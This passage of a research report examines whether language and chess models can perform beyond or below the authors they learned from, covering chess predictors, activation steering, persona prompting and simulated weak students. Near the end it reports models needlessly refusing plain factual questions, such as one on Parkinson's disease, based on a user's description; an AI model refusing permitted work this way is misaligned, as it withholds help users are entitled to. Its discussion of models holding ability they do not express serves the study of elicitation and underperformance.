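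The argument also assumes that the predictor estimates the relative probabilities of unlikely explanations correctly. In the example with four groups, lowering the initial share of AI-written pages from 0.01% to 0.0001% reduces the final probability of an AI author from about 95% to 15%. Both shares are so small that training would hardly penalise a model for confusing them. GPT-4's good calibration on exam questions is little evidence that a model would get such small probabilities right, because those questions had a few fixed options and known answers. A real model could therefore give an AI author a much higher or lower probability than the formula does, and the user would have difficulty telling which.

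In 2023, it looked doubtful that the model could extrapolate to future documents. Even when explicitly told to write from a future date, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the present. In the newspaper test, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, which might mean that it treated them as fiction. But the pattern was irregular, and it could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same one dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly believe the fiction explanation. They also removed from their paper an example where a future date had seemed to improve the output, because further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

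Training could make a model more likely to predict future text. Developers could feed the model its data in order of date, so that it always predicts text later than anything it has seen. Most of these predictions would reach only a short way ahead, and a model that learns to predict tomorrow's articles may not predict those of 2050 well. Developers could also label each document with its date and web address, then prompt the model with a future date and the address of a reliable site. Hubinger and colleagues want all such labels in training to be genuine, since a model that has seen false ones has a reason to doubt the label in a prompt.

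A capable predictor might also recognise the prompt as a prompt. If it assigns most of its probability to a user having made up the opening, the most likely continuation could be more of the user's prompt instead of the promised proof. Hubinger and colleagues think perfect fakes are an unpromising way to prevent this, because a fake document might need something much easier to check than to produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. They think it more realistic that a model could learn to recognise a made-up situation and still predict what would happen if it were real. It is uncertain whether ordinary training leads to this, but developers at least have commercial reasons to solve the problem, since a model that only extends its users' prompts is not much use.

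Hubinger and colleagues listed most of these matters as open questions for experiment. They proposed, for example, changing an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook so that space has seven dimensions. A model might ignore the change and reproduce the original, turn the passage into science fiction, or work out the correct physics for seven dimensions. Only the last would show the model applying its ability to a situation that no author in its data had described, and physicists could check the result.

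## 2024–2025: Chess models trained on players of known strength

Comparing a predictor's ability with that of the people it learned from is easier in chess than in physics or prose. Every online game is recorded in full, every player has a rating, and researchers can check each move with a chess engine that plays far better than people do. They can also train a model only on game records, so they know the strength of the players it learned from.

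A rating sums up a player's results in one number. Under the widely used Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw is worth half. A lead of 200 points should bring in about 76% of the points. Most of the games in the experiments below come from Lichess, a free chess site with a similar system. In 2020 the average rating there was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Ratings depend on the opponents, so a figure earned against people isn't directly comparable with one earned against programs.

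### Predicting weak players

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks trained to predict the next move in human games. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with the lowest band at 1100–1199 and the highest at 1900–1999. Unlike ordinary engines, Maia doesn't search through possible continuations before it outputs a move, because searching made it worse at predicting human moves.

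Each Maia was best at predicting players in or slightly above its own rating band, matching 50.8% to 52.9% of their moves. Versions of the Stockfish engine limited to looking a few moves ahead matched 33% to 41% of human moves. They also matched strong players better than weak ones, so weakening a strong engine did not make it play like a weak human player. *Chessformer*, a 2026 paper on the newest version of Maia, reports a 57.1% match rate for that version and 51.6% for the original on the same test.

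CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, was surprised to find that an "1100-rated style" exists. When a player made a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicted that exact mistake more than 25% of the time. It could not have done so if weak players chose good moves with random blunders mixed in. Chess players evidently make both the systematic errors and the random slips that Kulveit distinguished, and a predictor can learn the systematic ones.

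Even so, the weaker Maias play better than the people they learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each version plays above its band, but they give no ratings. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose mistakes tend to cancel out. They describe Maia's choice as the average move, but Maia plays the most probable move, which is the one that would win a vote. The votes of weak and strong players often agree, with Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choosing the same move in 65% of positions.

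### When a vote of weak players helps

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and 10% make each of six different blunders. A perfect predictor of these players that samples at a temperature of 1 plays the best move 40% of the time. If it instead always picks the most probable move, it plays the best move every time, even though most of the players blundered.

Now suppose 40% still find the best move, but 55% make the same blunder and 5% make a different one. The most probable move is now a blunder.

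| Players' mistakes | Right at temperature 1 | Right at temperature 0.5 | Right near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over six blunders | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| Mostly one shared blunder | 40% | 34% | 0% |

In a game with only these two kinds of position, always playing the most probable move would improve the average if more than 40% of the positions were the scattered kind. Real games contain both kinds. In one example position from Anderson and colleagues, the Maias trained on weaker players play a tempting but bad pawn move, while those trained on players rated about 1500 or higher avoid it.

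*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this kind of voting can improve play. The researchers took about a billion Lichess games from 2023 and trained separate networks on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks, called ChessFormers, had 50 million parameters and learned from the moves and results as text, without ratings or a picture of the board. They then played Stockfish at several sampling temperatures.

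At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the 1000 network at about 1450. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap, and no network exceeded its cap at a temperature of 1. The result at a temperature of 1 agrees with a proof in the paper that plain sampling can't beat the best player in the training data if every player is equally likely to have faced any given position.

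Most of the improvement came from a few moves in each game. In 100 games by the network capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. At the low temperature, the network's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at a temperature of 1. This fits the idea that beginners play many reasonable moves but lose through occasional blunders, which differ from person to person.

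A rise from below 1000 to around 1500 is large, but 1500 is only about average for Lichess. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. The vote also limits how much a better predictor would help. A superintelligent predictor that had correctly identified a game as one between 1000-rated players would estimate their most popular move almost perfectly. At a low temperature, it would play that move even if it could have beaten Stockfish. How far it played above its persona would depend on how scattered the players' mistakes were, not on its own chess ability.

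Zhang and colleagues argue that the network capped at 1500 failed because its training games were less diverse. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the training sets with higher caps. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three networks, and the measurement covers only positions that came up more than 100 times, mostly in openings and endgames. A simpler explanation is that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond a rating of 1500, whatever games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

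### Changing the network's estimate of skill

Voting improves play by changing how a program uses a network's probabilities, whereas Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, changed a network's internal activity. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), he trained two small GPT-style networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games, without giving them rules or ratings. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300.

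Karvonen used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to test whether the networks estimated players' strength. The probe had to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 partway through a game. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network. A probe on an untrained network was right 69.3% of the time, so part of the task is easy, but the trained network had clearly learned something about skill.

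Karvonen then made the network play from positions reached by 20 random moves. Its score against Stockfish dropped from 69.6% to 16.7%. This result alone has the same two possible explanations as the Codex result. The network might have been predicting the moves of weak players, since strong players don't open a game at random, or it might have been unable to play well from such unfamiliar positions.

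To separate these explanations, Karvonen computed a "skill direction" by averaging the network's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Karvonen then added a small multiple of this direction to the network's activity throughout each game, or subtracted it to make the network play worse. The percentages below are scores against Stockfish over 5,000 games, counting each draw as half a win.

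| Network and opening | Unchanged | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After the random moves, adding the skill direction restored about half of the points the larger network had lost. By the Elo formula, going from 16.7% to 43.2% is an improvement of about 230 rating points.

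This is direct evidence that the network had ability it did not express. The added direction is the same at every move of every game, so it can't contain information about which move is good in the current position, and the network must already have been able to find the better moves. The random moves also stayed in its context, so the improvement can't have come from removing them.

The pattern in the table also favours the explanation based on weak players. If the skill direction improved the network's play in general, it should have helped a great deal from a normal start too, but there it added only 2.7 percentage points for the larger network. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training games, rated 1690, was already stronger than the network, so the network was playing about as well as it could. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.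 This supports the same explanation, although the probe is less reliable here because it was trained on ordinary games.

Karvonen's method did not restore the other half of the lost points. The random positions may be harder for the network, or adding one fixed direction may be too crude a way to change its estimate of skill. Karvonen also reports the best of several settings, which probably makes the recovery look somewhat larger than it would be with a typical setting.

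A later experiment used Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' rating band as an input. Researchers can therefore change the implied skill without changing the position or putting bad moves in the context. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones.

Probes trained to detect 172 chess concepts in Maia-2's network activity, such as control of particular squares and threats to the queen, were about 96% accurate on average. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between rating bands. Maia-2 therefore represented these concepts almost equally well whether it was playing as a novice or as a strong player.

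Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's activity into probabilities for moves. On positions not used in this training, the share of best moves at rating settings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on activity from the highest rating setting kept most of the improvement at lower settings.

These figures show what a small amount of training can bring out under favourable conditions, since the researchers selected positions that Maia-2 could already solve at higher ratings and trained a separate final layer for each concept. The results are still evidence about whether a predictor playing a weak persona runs the weak player's faulty procedure or works out something better and adjusts it. Much of what Maia-2 needed to choose the best move was still present just before the final layer, which is closer to the second possibility.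 The probes alone would be weaker evidence, because a network can represent a threat without having found the right reply.

### Learning from a superhuman source

A predictor trained on a source stronger than people should be able to reach a higher level, which follows from the earlier argument about engine games in training data. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict estimates made by the chess engine Stockfish 16. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. To play, a program applied the network to each legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted value, without looking further ahead.

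| Player | Rating against bots | Rating against people | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2054 | – | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million | 2156 | – | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish with the same time limit as in training | 2713 | – | 99.8% |

A rating of 2895 against people is grandmaster level, but it isn't directly comparable to Stockfish's 2713, which was earned against bots. Against bots, the largest network was rated 414 points below Stockfish, its teacher. The Elo formula predicts that it would score about 8% against Stockfish with that gap. The network also had a little help from Stockfish, which chose among its top moves in some positions that were already won.

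Memorisation can't explain this result, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. The network had learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations well, even on new positions. A stronger source therefore raised the ceiling on the network's ability, but the network remained weaker than Stockfish. Stockfish searches ahead, while the network does a fixed amount of computation for each move. With the number of parameters held constant, making a small network deeper stopped helping at around 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

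These networks also had richer training data than a text predictor gets. Stockfish had assessed every legal move, including the bad ones, while a game record or an essay contains only the moves played or the words written. A 9-million-parameter network trained only to predict Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network trained on Stockfish's assessments of all legal moves. Most of the difference seems to come from the number of training examples, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves and only one preferred move.

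### Ways to exceed every author

Even the strongest of these networks did not exceed its source, while the weakest ChessFormer exceeded every player it had learned from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish several ways a model can exceed its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and gave each simulated author a different mixture of true and false beliefs. They then trained language models on short texts by these simulated authors and tested how many true facts the models could complete.

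| How the model exceeds its authors | What the training data need | Result on the invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging out errors | Authors make different mistakes | Over 80% correct when each of 100 authors knew 20% |
| Picking the best author for each case | Authors write more about what they know | Nearly 100% with enough authors, even when each knew 1% |
| Combining different authors' knowledge | Many examples of how facts combine | 34% correct, against 20% for a simple shortcut |

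Averaging out errors is the same mechanism as the vote described above, and it again worked only at a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model was right about as often as a single author.

Picking the best author can work without a low temperature. Take the two specialists from the beginning of the report, who are each right 95% of the time in their own field and 60% in the other's. If both write equally often about both fields, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 averages 77.5%, the same as either of them. If 90% of the text on each field comes from its own specialist, the predictor scores

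0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915

or 91.5%. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two authors, plain sampling can beat both only if the better author on a question also tends to be the one more likely to write about it. The proof in *Transcendence* that plain sampling can't win doesn't apply here, because it assumes that all the authors face the same questions equally often.

Combining knowledge was much harder. One author might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but no single author knew both, and the model had to give the founder's birthplace. After training on 80,000 combinations that individual authors did know, the model got 34% of the combinations that no author knew right, and varied phrasing raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got over 60%, because at least one author knew each step and the model just had to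 pick the right author twice. A text predictor that writes out its intermediate steps might therefore produce an argument that no individual could have written, even if each step was known to somebody in its training data.

The ChessFormer results mainly show errors averaging out. Some of the improvement may have come from picking the best author for each position, since some players may know certain openings better than others do, but the experiments don't measure this separately. They do require some generalisation, because most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once, and the network has to estimate which move players would choose most often there. None of the chess experiments shows a predictor finding moves that were beyond every author it learned from. Abreu and colleagues note that their categories leave out "skill discovery", which a predictor might need if it had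 to prove a theorem beyond any mathematician.

Averaging out errors only partly carries over to text. In chess, votes for the same move add up because there are only a few dozen legal moves. An essay can be worded in countless ways, and choosing the most probable token at each step does not find the essay's most popular argument. It can produce the repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2. Voting is more promising when the answer is short. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on a reading test with short answers, although they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

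Text also contains many shared mistakes, such as the superstition about broken mirrors, and voting can't remove those. Picking the best author should transfer to text better, because lawyers write more about law than other people do. It works less well on subjects such as diet, where untrained people also write a lot.

One direction raised the level of play of Karvonen's network, but it is less clear whether one could do the same for a language model's writing. A single rating describes a chess player's strength fairly well, but a person can be a careless speller and an excellent mathematician.

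## 2023–2026: Expert and novice personas in chat models

The chess experiments varied a player's implied strength through ratings, sampling or the network's internal activity. Chat model users mostly vary it by telling the model who it is, such as a lawyer or a pupil who struggles with maths. Post-training has already taught the model a persona, the Assistant, so the description has to compete with that training. Since 2023, researchers have tested hundreds of such descriptions. Weak personas have often lowered a model's scores, sometimes by a lot, but expert personas have rarely raised them much above its scores with no persona.

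### Experts and children

Many of the tests use MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, which answer it would choose if it were a particular kind of person. It did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one. This order held in all four of MMLU's broad fields.

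The experiment shows that the implied author can affect the score. It doesn't show that an expert persona beats the default level, because every prompt named some persona. The neutral personas were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person", and an average student may well do worse than the Assistant.

Salewski and colleagues also varied the persona's age. In one game, Vicuna chose ten times between two options with unknown average payoffs. It earned more as the stated age rose from 2 to 20, but its earnings did not change significantly from 20 to 60. The younger personas also spent more turns exploring, as children do in similar experiments.

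The largest effect came from descriptions of cars. ChatGPT described 196 car models in about 45 words each, and an image classifier used the descriptions, with the cars' names removed, to identify photographs. The classifier was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it wrote as a twenty-year-old. The two-year-old's descriptions covered things like the car's sound and the feeling of riding in it, so ChatGPT was leaving out information it could have given. But a vague description is easier to produce than a convincing wrong answer, because ChatGPT only has to leave out details.

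### Compared with no persona

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included the missing comparison with giving the question alone. They tried 162 roles, from mother to software engineer, on 2,410 MMLU questions and several families of open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most roles made no significant difference, some did worse than the question alone, and none did significantly better. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B were insensitive to all 162 roles. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than other roles, which agrees with the Vicuna result.

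Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably when they chose the best role for each question after seeing the answers, but their methods for predicting that role in advance often did no better than picking at random. The gain is weak evidence of hidden ability, because a model that answers a four-option question in 162 roles will often be right at least once by luck.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested seven chat models, including GPT-4, on a different set of 162 personas. They also tested 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant" to measure how much results vary with wording alone. Averaged across the models, MMLU accuracy rose with the persona's level of education, from high school to college to graduate school. The author mixture predicts this order, which would be surprising if personas only distracted the models.

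The expert personas were less impressive. The table gives their ranks among all the personas, the rewordings and the prompt with no persona, where 1 is best.

| Subject | No persona, own subject | Average matching expert, own subject | Best matching expert, own subject | Average matching expert, all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 | 75 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 | 60.3 |
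| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 | 90.6 |

Expert personas that matched the subject sometimes scored higher than the prompt with no persona, but in three of the four subjects their average did not. (Psychology had only one matching persona.) All of these personas ranked much lower on MMLU as a whole, where the prompt with no persona ranked first. This pattern would appear if the model simulated the limits of each expert's knowledge, such as a lawyer's ignorance of physics, or if it did worse whenever the persona didn't fit the question.

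GPT-4's performance varied least across personas, with a gap of 4.58 percentage points between its best and worst. GPT-3.5's gap was 20.77 points, averaged across three sets of questions. GPT-3.5 did worst as a person with a fascist ideology, so the gap reflects more than differences in education or skill.

### Better style, worse answers

More recent work distinguishes how a reply reads from whether it is correct. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and that longer descriptions of the same experts lowered it to 66.3%. The paper also reports results on MT-Bench, where another language model grades open-ended replies out of ten. Expert personas raised the grade for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, but lowered it for coding by 0.65 and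 for maths by 0.10.

In one example, Mistral-7B was asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when given a maths expert persona. In another example, Qwen did better with a writing expert persona, adding a subject line and specific questions to its draft of an email to a supervisor. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona helps with habits the model acquired in post-training, such as format and tone, but interferes with recalling facts from pre-training. The scores fit this explanation, but the experiments don't show what caused the interference.

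When a model's score changes with the persona, the skill of the implied author may not have changed. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Every persona improved their replies on reasoning, coding and science, whatever the persona's field. Any long description seems to have prompted these models to reason more. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that details irrelevant to the task, such as a name or a colour, often lowered accuracy even in the largest models tested.

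The same division appears in advice and other open-ended writing. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles. Overall quality differed little, but the character of the replies changed considerably. Roles helped most with advice in medicine and psychology. The judges were language models, which the paper warns may favour the long answers and professional vocabulary that expert roles tend to produce. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) therefore checks for costs as well as gains, including whether a role leads the model to add specific but unsupported real-world details.

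### A whole file about an expert

A one-line role gives a model very little information about whom to simulate. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) tested a tool he built that collects a named expert's public work and condenses it into a file of several pages. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used such files for four experts. Kassis compared the files with a one-line persona, a profile a model had written from memory, a keyword search of the same sources, and no persona.

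The file helped with obscure facts about the expert. With it, the agent correctly answered all 20 questions about positions that appeared in a single source, though Kassis had written the questions from the same material. Keyword search got 15 to 17 right, and no condition without access to the sources got more than 10. The gains came from new information in the context, so they are weak evidence of ability the model already had.

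Kassis found no improvement in judgement, but the tests left almost no room for one. The agent found 94–97% of the problems planted in engineering tasks in every condition. It also scored 94–100% on 16 new scenarios that called for the expert's principles, about as well as it had with no persona.

The one-line persona and the profile from memory also led the agent to attribute positions that the sources didn't support, between one and four times on the 20 obscure questions, compared with none for the agent with no persona. The difference is small, but this behavior resembles that of the Hollywood expert Nardo described, a character who always has an answer.

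An expert's earlier work may also convey less than hoped about how they think. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models papers by a well-known AI researcher and asked them to approach a new problem as that researcher would. A language model rated, out of 5, how similar the responses were to what the researcher actually wrote. Llama 3.1 scored 3.22 with no papers, 3.13 with the researcher's papers on other topics and 3.44 with their papers on the same topic. It scored 2.94 with another researcher's papers, so the researcher's own papers on other topics did contain some useful signal. These scores measure resemblance, and a model could do better research than the researcher while resembling them less.

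### Told to be bad at maths

Lowering a model's level ought to be easier than raising it, since the model needs no ability it lacks. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer as a middle-school pupil who was either good or bad at maths. They described the weak pupil in detail, listing careless arithmetic, anxiety, lack of confidence and reliance on finger-counting, and told the models to make realistic mistakes. Single-sentence descriptions had made no difference in early trials.

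The models answered 100 school maths problems three times each. For the last column, they also reviewed their first answer and revised it to fit the weak pupil better.

| Model | No persona | Strong pupil | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
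| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Playing a strong pupil changed no model's accuracy by more than three percentage points. Playing a weak pupil lowered accuracy by between 0 and 25 or 30 points, and the size of the drop had no simple relation to the model's ability. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, didn't fall at all, although its answers as a weak pupil read quite differently from its answers as a strong one. Models often made a mistake in character and then corrected it, and o1 did this most. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that the models corrected themselves because they had been trained to check their own work.

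Claude's 27% shows that a strong chat model could keep giving wrong answers when a prompt demanded them strongly enough, but not that it could hold a chosen level. The experiment didn't compare Claude with real pupils, and the prompt explicitly asked for mistakes, so Claude may have made as many as it could. Its level was also unstable. Adding a description of the pupil's race raised the weak pupil's first-attempt accuracy from 74% to 88–90%, whichever race the prompt named.

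Adding an example of a weak pupil's work to the prompt raised Claude's accuracy as a weak pupil from 74.0% to 93.3%, and GPT-4o's from 79.3% to 88.0%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 68.6%. The example contained confused reasoning and a wrong answer, much like the buggy examples in the Codex experiment, so a text predictor should have continued in the same way. In at least some chat models, errors in the context no longer made errors in the next answer more likely.

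### Simulated students

Teachers and test designers want to know how real students would do, so a simulated student has to match which questions real students miss as well as how many. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked over 20 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 4,000 exam questions, then compared the models' rankings with the questions' known difficulty for real students. The average correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

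The models estimated difficulty as themselves and as weak, average and strong students. No single student persona helped consistently. Averaging all four estimates raised the mean correlation to 0.35 and GPT-5's to 0.47, perhaps because averaging cancels out noise. Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions. The models' mistakes matched the students' difficulties even less well than the models' estimates did, and prompting them to answer as weak students did little to suppress what they knew.

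These results point to two separate problems. A model playing a student may give the right answer because it fails to hold back what it knows, or because it doesn't know that a student would get the question wrong. Post-training could cause the first problem. The second is a failure of prediction, which a superintelligent predictor should not have.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that models that are weaker at maths often simulate struggling students better. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which the most capable models were the least able to suppress their knowledge. However, a weak model may make a weak student's mistakes simply because it can't do the maths either, whether or not it understands the student. A small GPT-3 model, for example, would fail a hard sum in any persona.

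Strong models also drift out of a novice persona over a conversation. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave simulated students feedback on their wrong answers. A student with a real misconception should respond more to feedback that addresses it. Models that could solve the problem unaided often switched to a new answer whatever the feedback contained. Weaker models responded to detailed feedback, but it made little difference whether the feedback addressed the misconception. Asking the model to reflect on its wrong answer first didn't help. The models could write a passage of reasoning based on a misconception but couldn't maintain that misconception through the conversation.

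*StudentSim* (2026) calls the general problem the "competence paradox" and cites studies in which simulated students differed from real ones in accuracy and in the kinds of errors they made. Teachers in another study found the simulated students too attentive and too articulate. Strong chat models of 2024 and 2025 could thus imitate a weak student's manner and, with enough pressure, get a weak student's score, but they were poor at staying at a steady level and at making the mistakes such a student would make.

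### Who is asking

A prompt can also describe the reader. Zheng and colleagues tried both "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer", and the models did slightly better with the second kind of prompt.

A base model treats clues about the person asking as clues about the whole document, so a badly spelled question suggests a forum where the replies are careless too. A chat model might instead give a worse answer because the Assistant adjusts to what the user seems to need. *Who's Asking?* (2025) added descriptions of users to factual questions and compared the answers with those given without descriptions. In 868 cases, a model responded that it didn't know something it had answered when there was no description. In one of these, a model correctly answered a plain question about Parkinson's disease, but when the user was described as a retiree, it treated the question as a request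 for medical advice and declined to answer. Models were also likely to refuse questions from a user described as a skilled safecracker, even on unrelated subjects.

In these cases the model clearly had an ability that it didn't express, but the cause was a refusal, not the Assistant imitating a less able author. These refusals also differ from cases in which a model gives a less educated user a worse answer, which the user would find much harder to notice. The paper dates from October 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the leading models, so it is weak evidence about how chat models treat users now.

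### Selecting a persona and playing it

Two analyses from 2026 help explain why persona descriptions have such uneven effects. In the author mixture, context changes how much weight each author gets. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training largely removes this flexibility for personality, so that the Assistant keeps nearly all the weight whatever the context contains and follows a description of someone else as an instruction. In their tests, post-trained models predicted their own text very well and human text much less well, while base models predicted the two about equally well.

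Kang and colleagues add that a short description never picks out one person. "Bad at maths" fits someone who can't do fractions and someone who panics in exams, so two runs of the same prompt may produce different pupils. They recommend giving a base model samples of a particular person's dialogue. They also propose "tandem models", in which a base model writes several possible replies and a post-trained model chooses one without editing it. They tested imitation of how people talk, and did not establish how well this would reproduce a person's skill. If the person is a weak pupil, a post-trained model that prefers correct answers could again make the pupil seem too capable.

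Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, divide the process into two steps. In persona selection, the task and the prompt determine which version of a persona the model adopts. In persona realisation, the model turns that version into a complete answer. If z is the version adopted, then

P(output | task, prompt) = Σ P(z | task, prompt) × P(output | task, z), summed over z

They write it with an integral because z is continuous. A prompt changes a model's score by moving weight between versions that do better or worse on the task. The invented numbers below show how a prompt could greatly change the selection without improving the score.

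| Version of the persona | Right answers | Weight with no persona prompt | Weight with an expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Assistant | 85% | 90% | 40% |
| Careful expert | 90% | 5% | 40% |
| Character who sounds like an expert | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Average score | | 84% | 82% |

The careful expert becomes eight times as likely, but the average score falls because the impostor also becomes more likely. On an easier task, where the impostor does no harm, the same prompt would have almost no effect. In the experiments by Zhang, You and colleagues, one fixed prompt describing a responsible professional helped on some tasks, changed little on others and did harm on several. Their tests concerned conduct, such as asking for missing information or questioning a false premise, so they don't directly measure ability.

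The division also fits the maths pupils. When o1 adopted the voice of a struggling pupil and still got every answer right, it had apparently selected the persona but failed to realise it. A model that ignored the description would have failed at selection.

This account is hard to test, though, because nobody can observe z directly. It also assumes that the prompt affects the answer only by changing which version the model adopts. The MMLU results suggest that a long description makes the model worse at recalling facts whichever version it adopts, which would make that assumption false. One could keep the assumption by counting an expert with impaired recall as another version, but with enough versions the formula can fit any result.

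### Why expert prompts do so little

The small effect of expert personas has at least three possible explanations. A chat model may already write near the limit of its ability, since post-training rewards correct answers. The persona may change only the style of the answers. Or a persona description may be too weak a form of conditioning to bring out an ability the model has.

The maths and MMLU results fit the idea that the default is already high. A model that loses 25 points as a weak pupil but gains nothing as a strong one is probably close to the top of its range on those questions. However, the strongest models scored 97–99% on the maths problems, and Claude Sonnet 5 with no persona found 95–97% of the problems planted in the engineering tasks, so no prompt could raise those scores much. The MMLU score of 71.6% leaves more room for improvement, but the model may not know the other answers.

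Much of the effect of expert personas on open-ended writing is clearly stylistic. But personas must change more than style, because having models simulate different education levels or weak pupils changed how many questions they answered correctly.

Longer expert descriptions lowered MMLU accuracy further, which for factual questions counts against the explanation that persona descriptions are just too weak. The explanation fits the weak pupil persona better, since a one-sentence description had no effect and a detailed one had a considerable effect. Written descriptions may also all be weak compared with other methods. Karvonen's chess network recovered about half of its lost points when he changed its internal activity, without using a written description.

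For short factual questions, the best explanation is therefore that the model already performs near the limit of its ability by default. Whether this is also true for harder work is unclear, because most of these tests were either multiple-choice or too easy for the model.

A better test would use difficult problems with checkable answers, on which a chat model succeeds perhaps 40% of the time. Researchers would compare an expert description with an irrelevant one of the same length. They would then try stronger conditioning, such as long samples of real experts' work on other problems or a change to the model's internal activity like Karvonen's. Finally, they would train the model briefly on a few correct solutions, too few to teach it the subject. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of accuracy:

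| Explanation | Expert description | Stronger conditioning | Brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default is near the held ability | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Personas change only style | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Descriptions are too weak | Little or no gain | Gain | Gain |

Running the same test on the model's base version would show whether post-training had weakened the persona's effect. Giving both versions a novice persona and comparing their answers with those of real novices would show whether either can consistently answer below its own ability level.

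## 2024–2026: What post-training does to the level of ability

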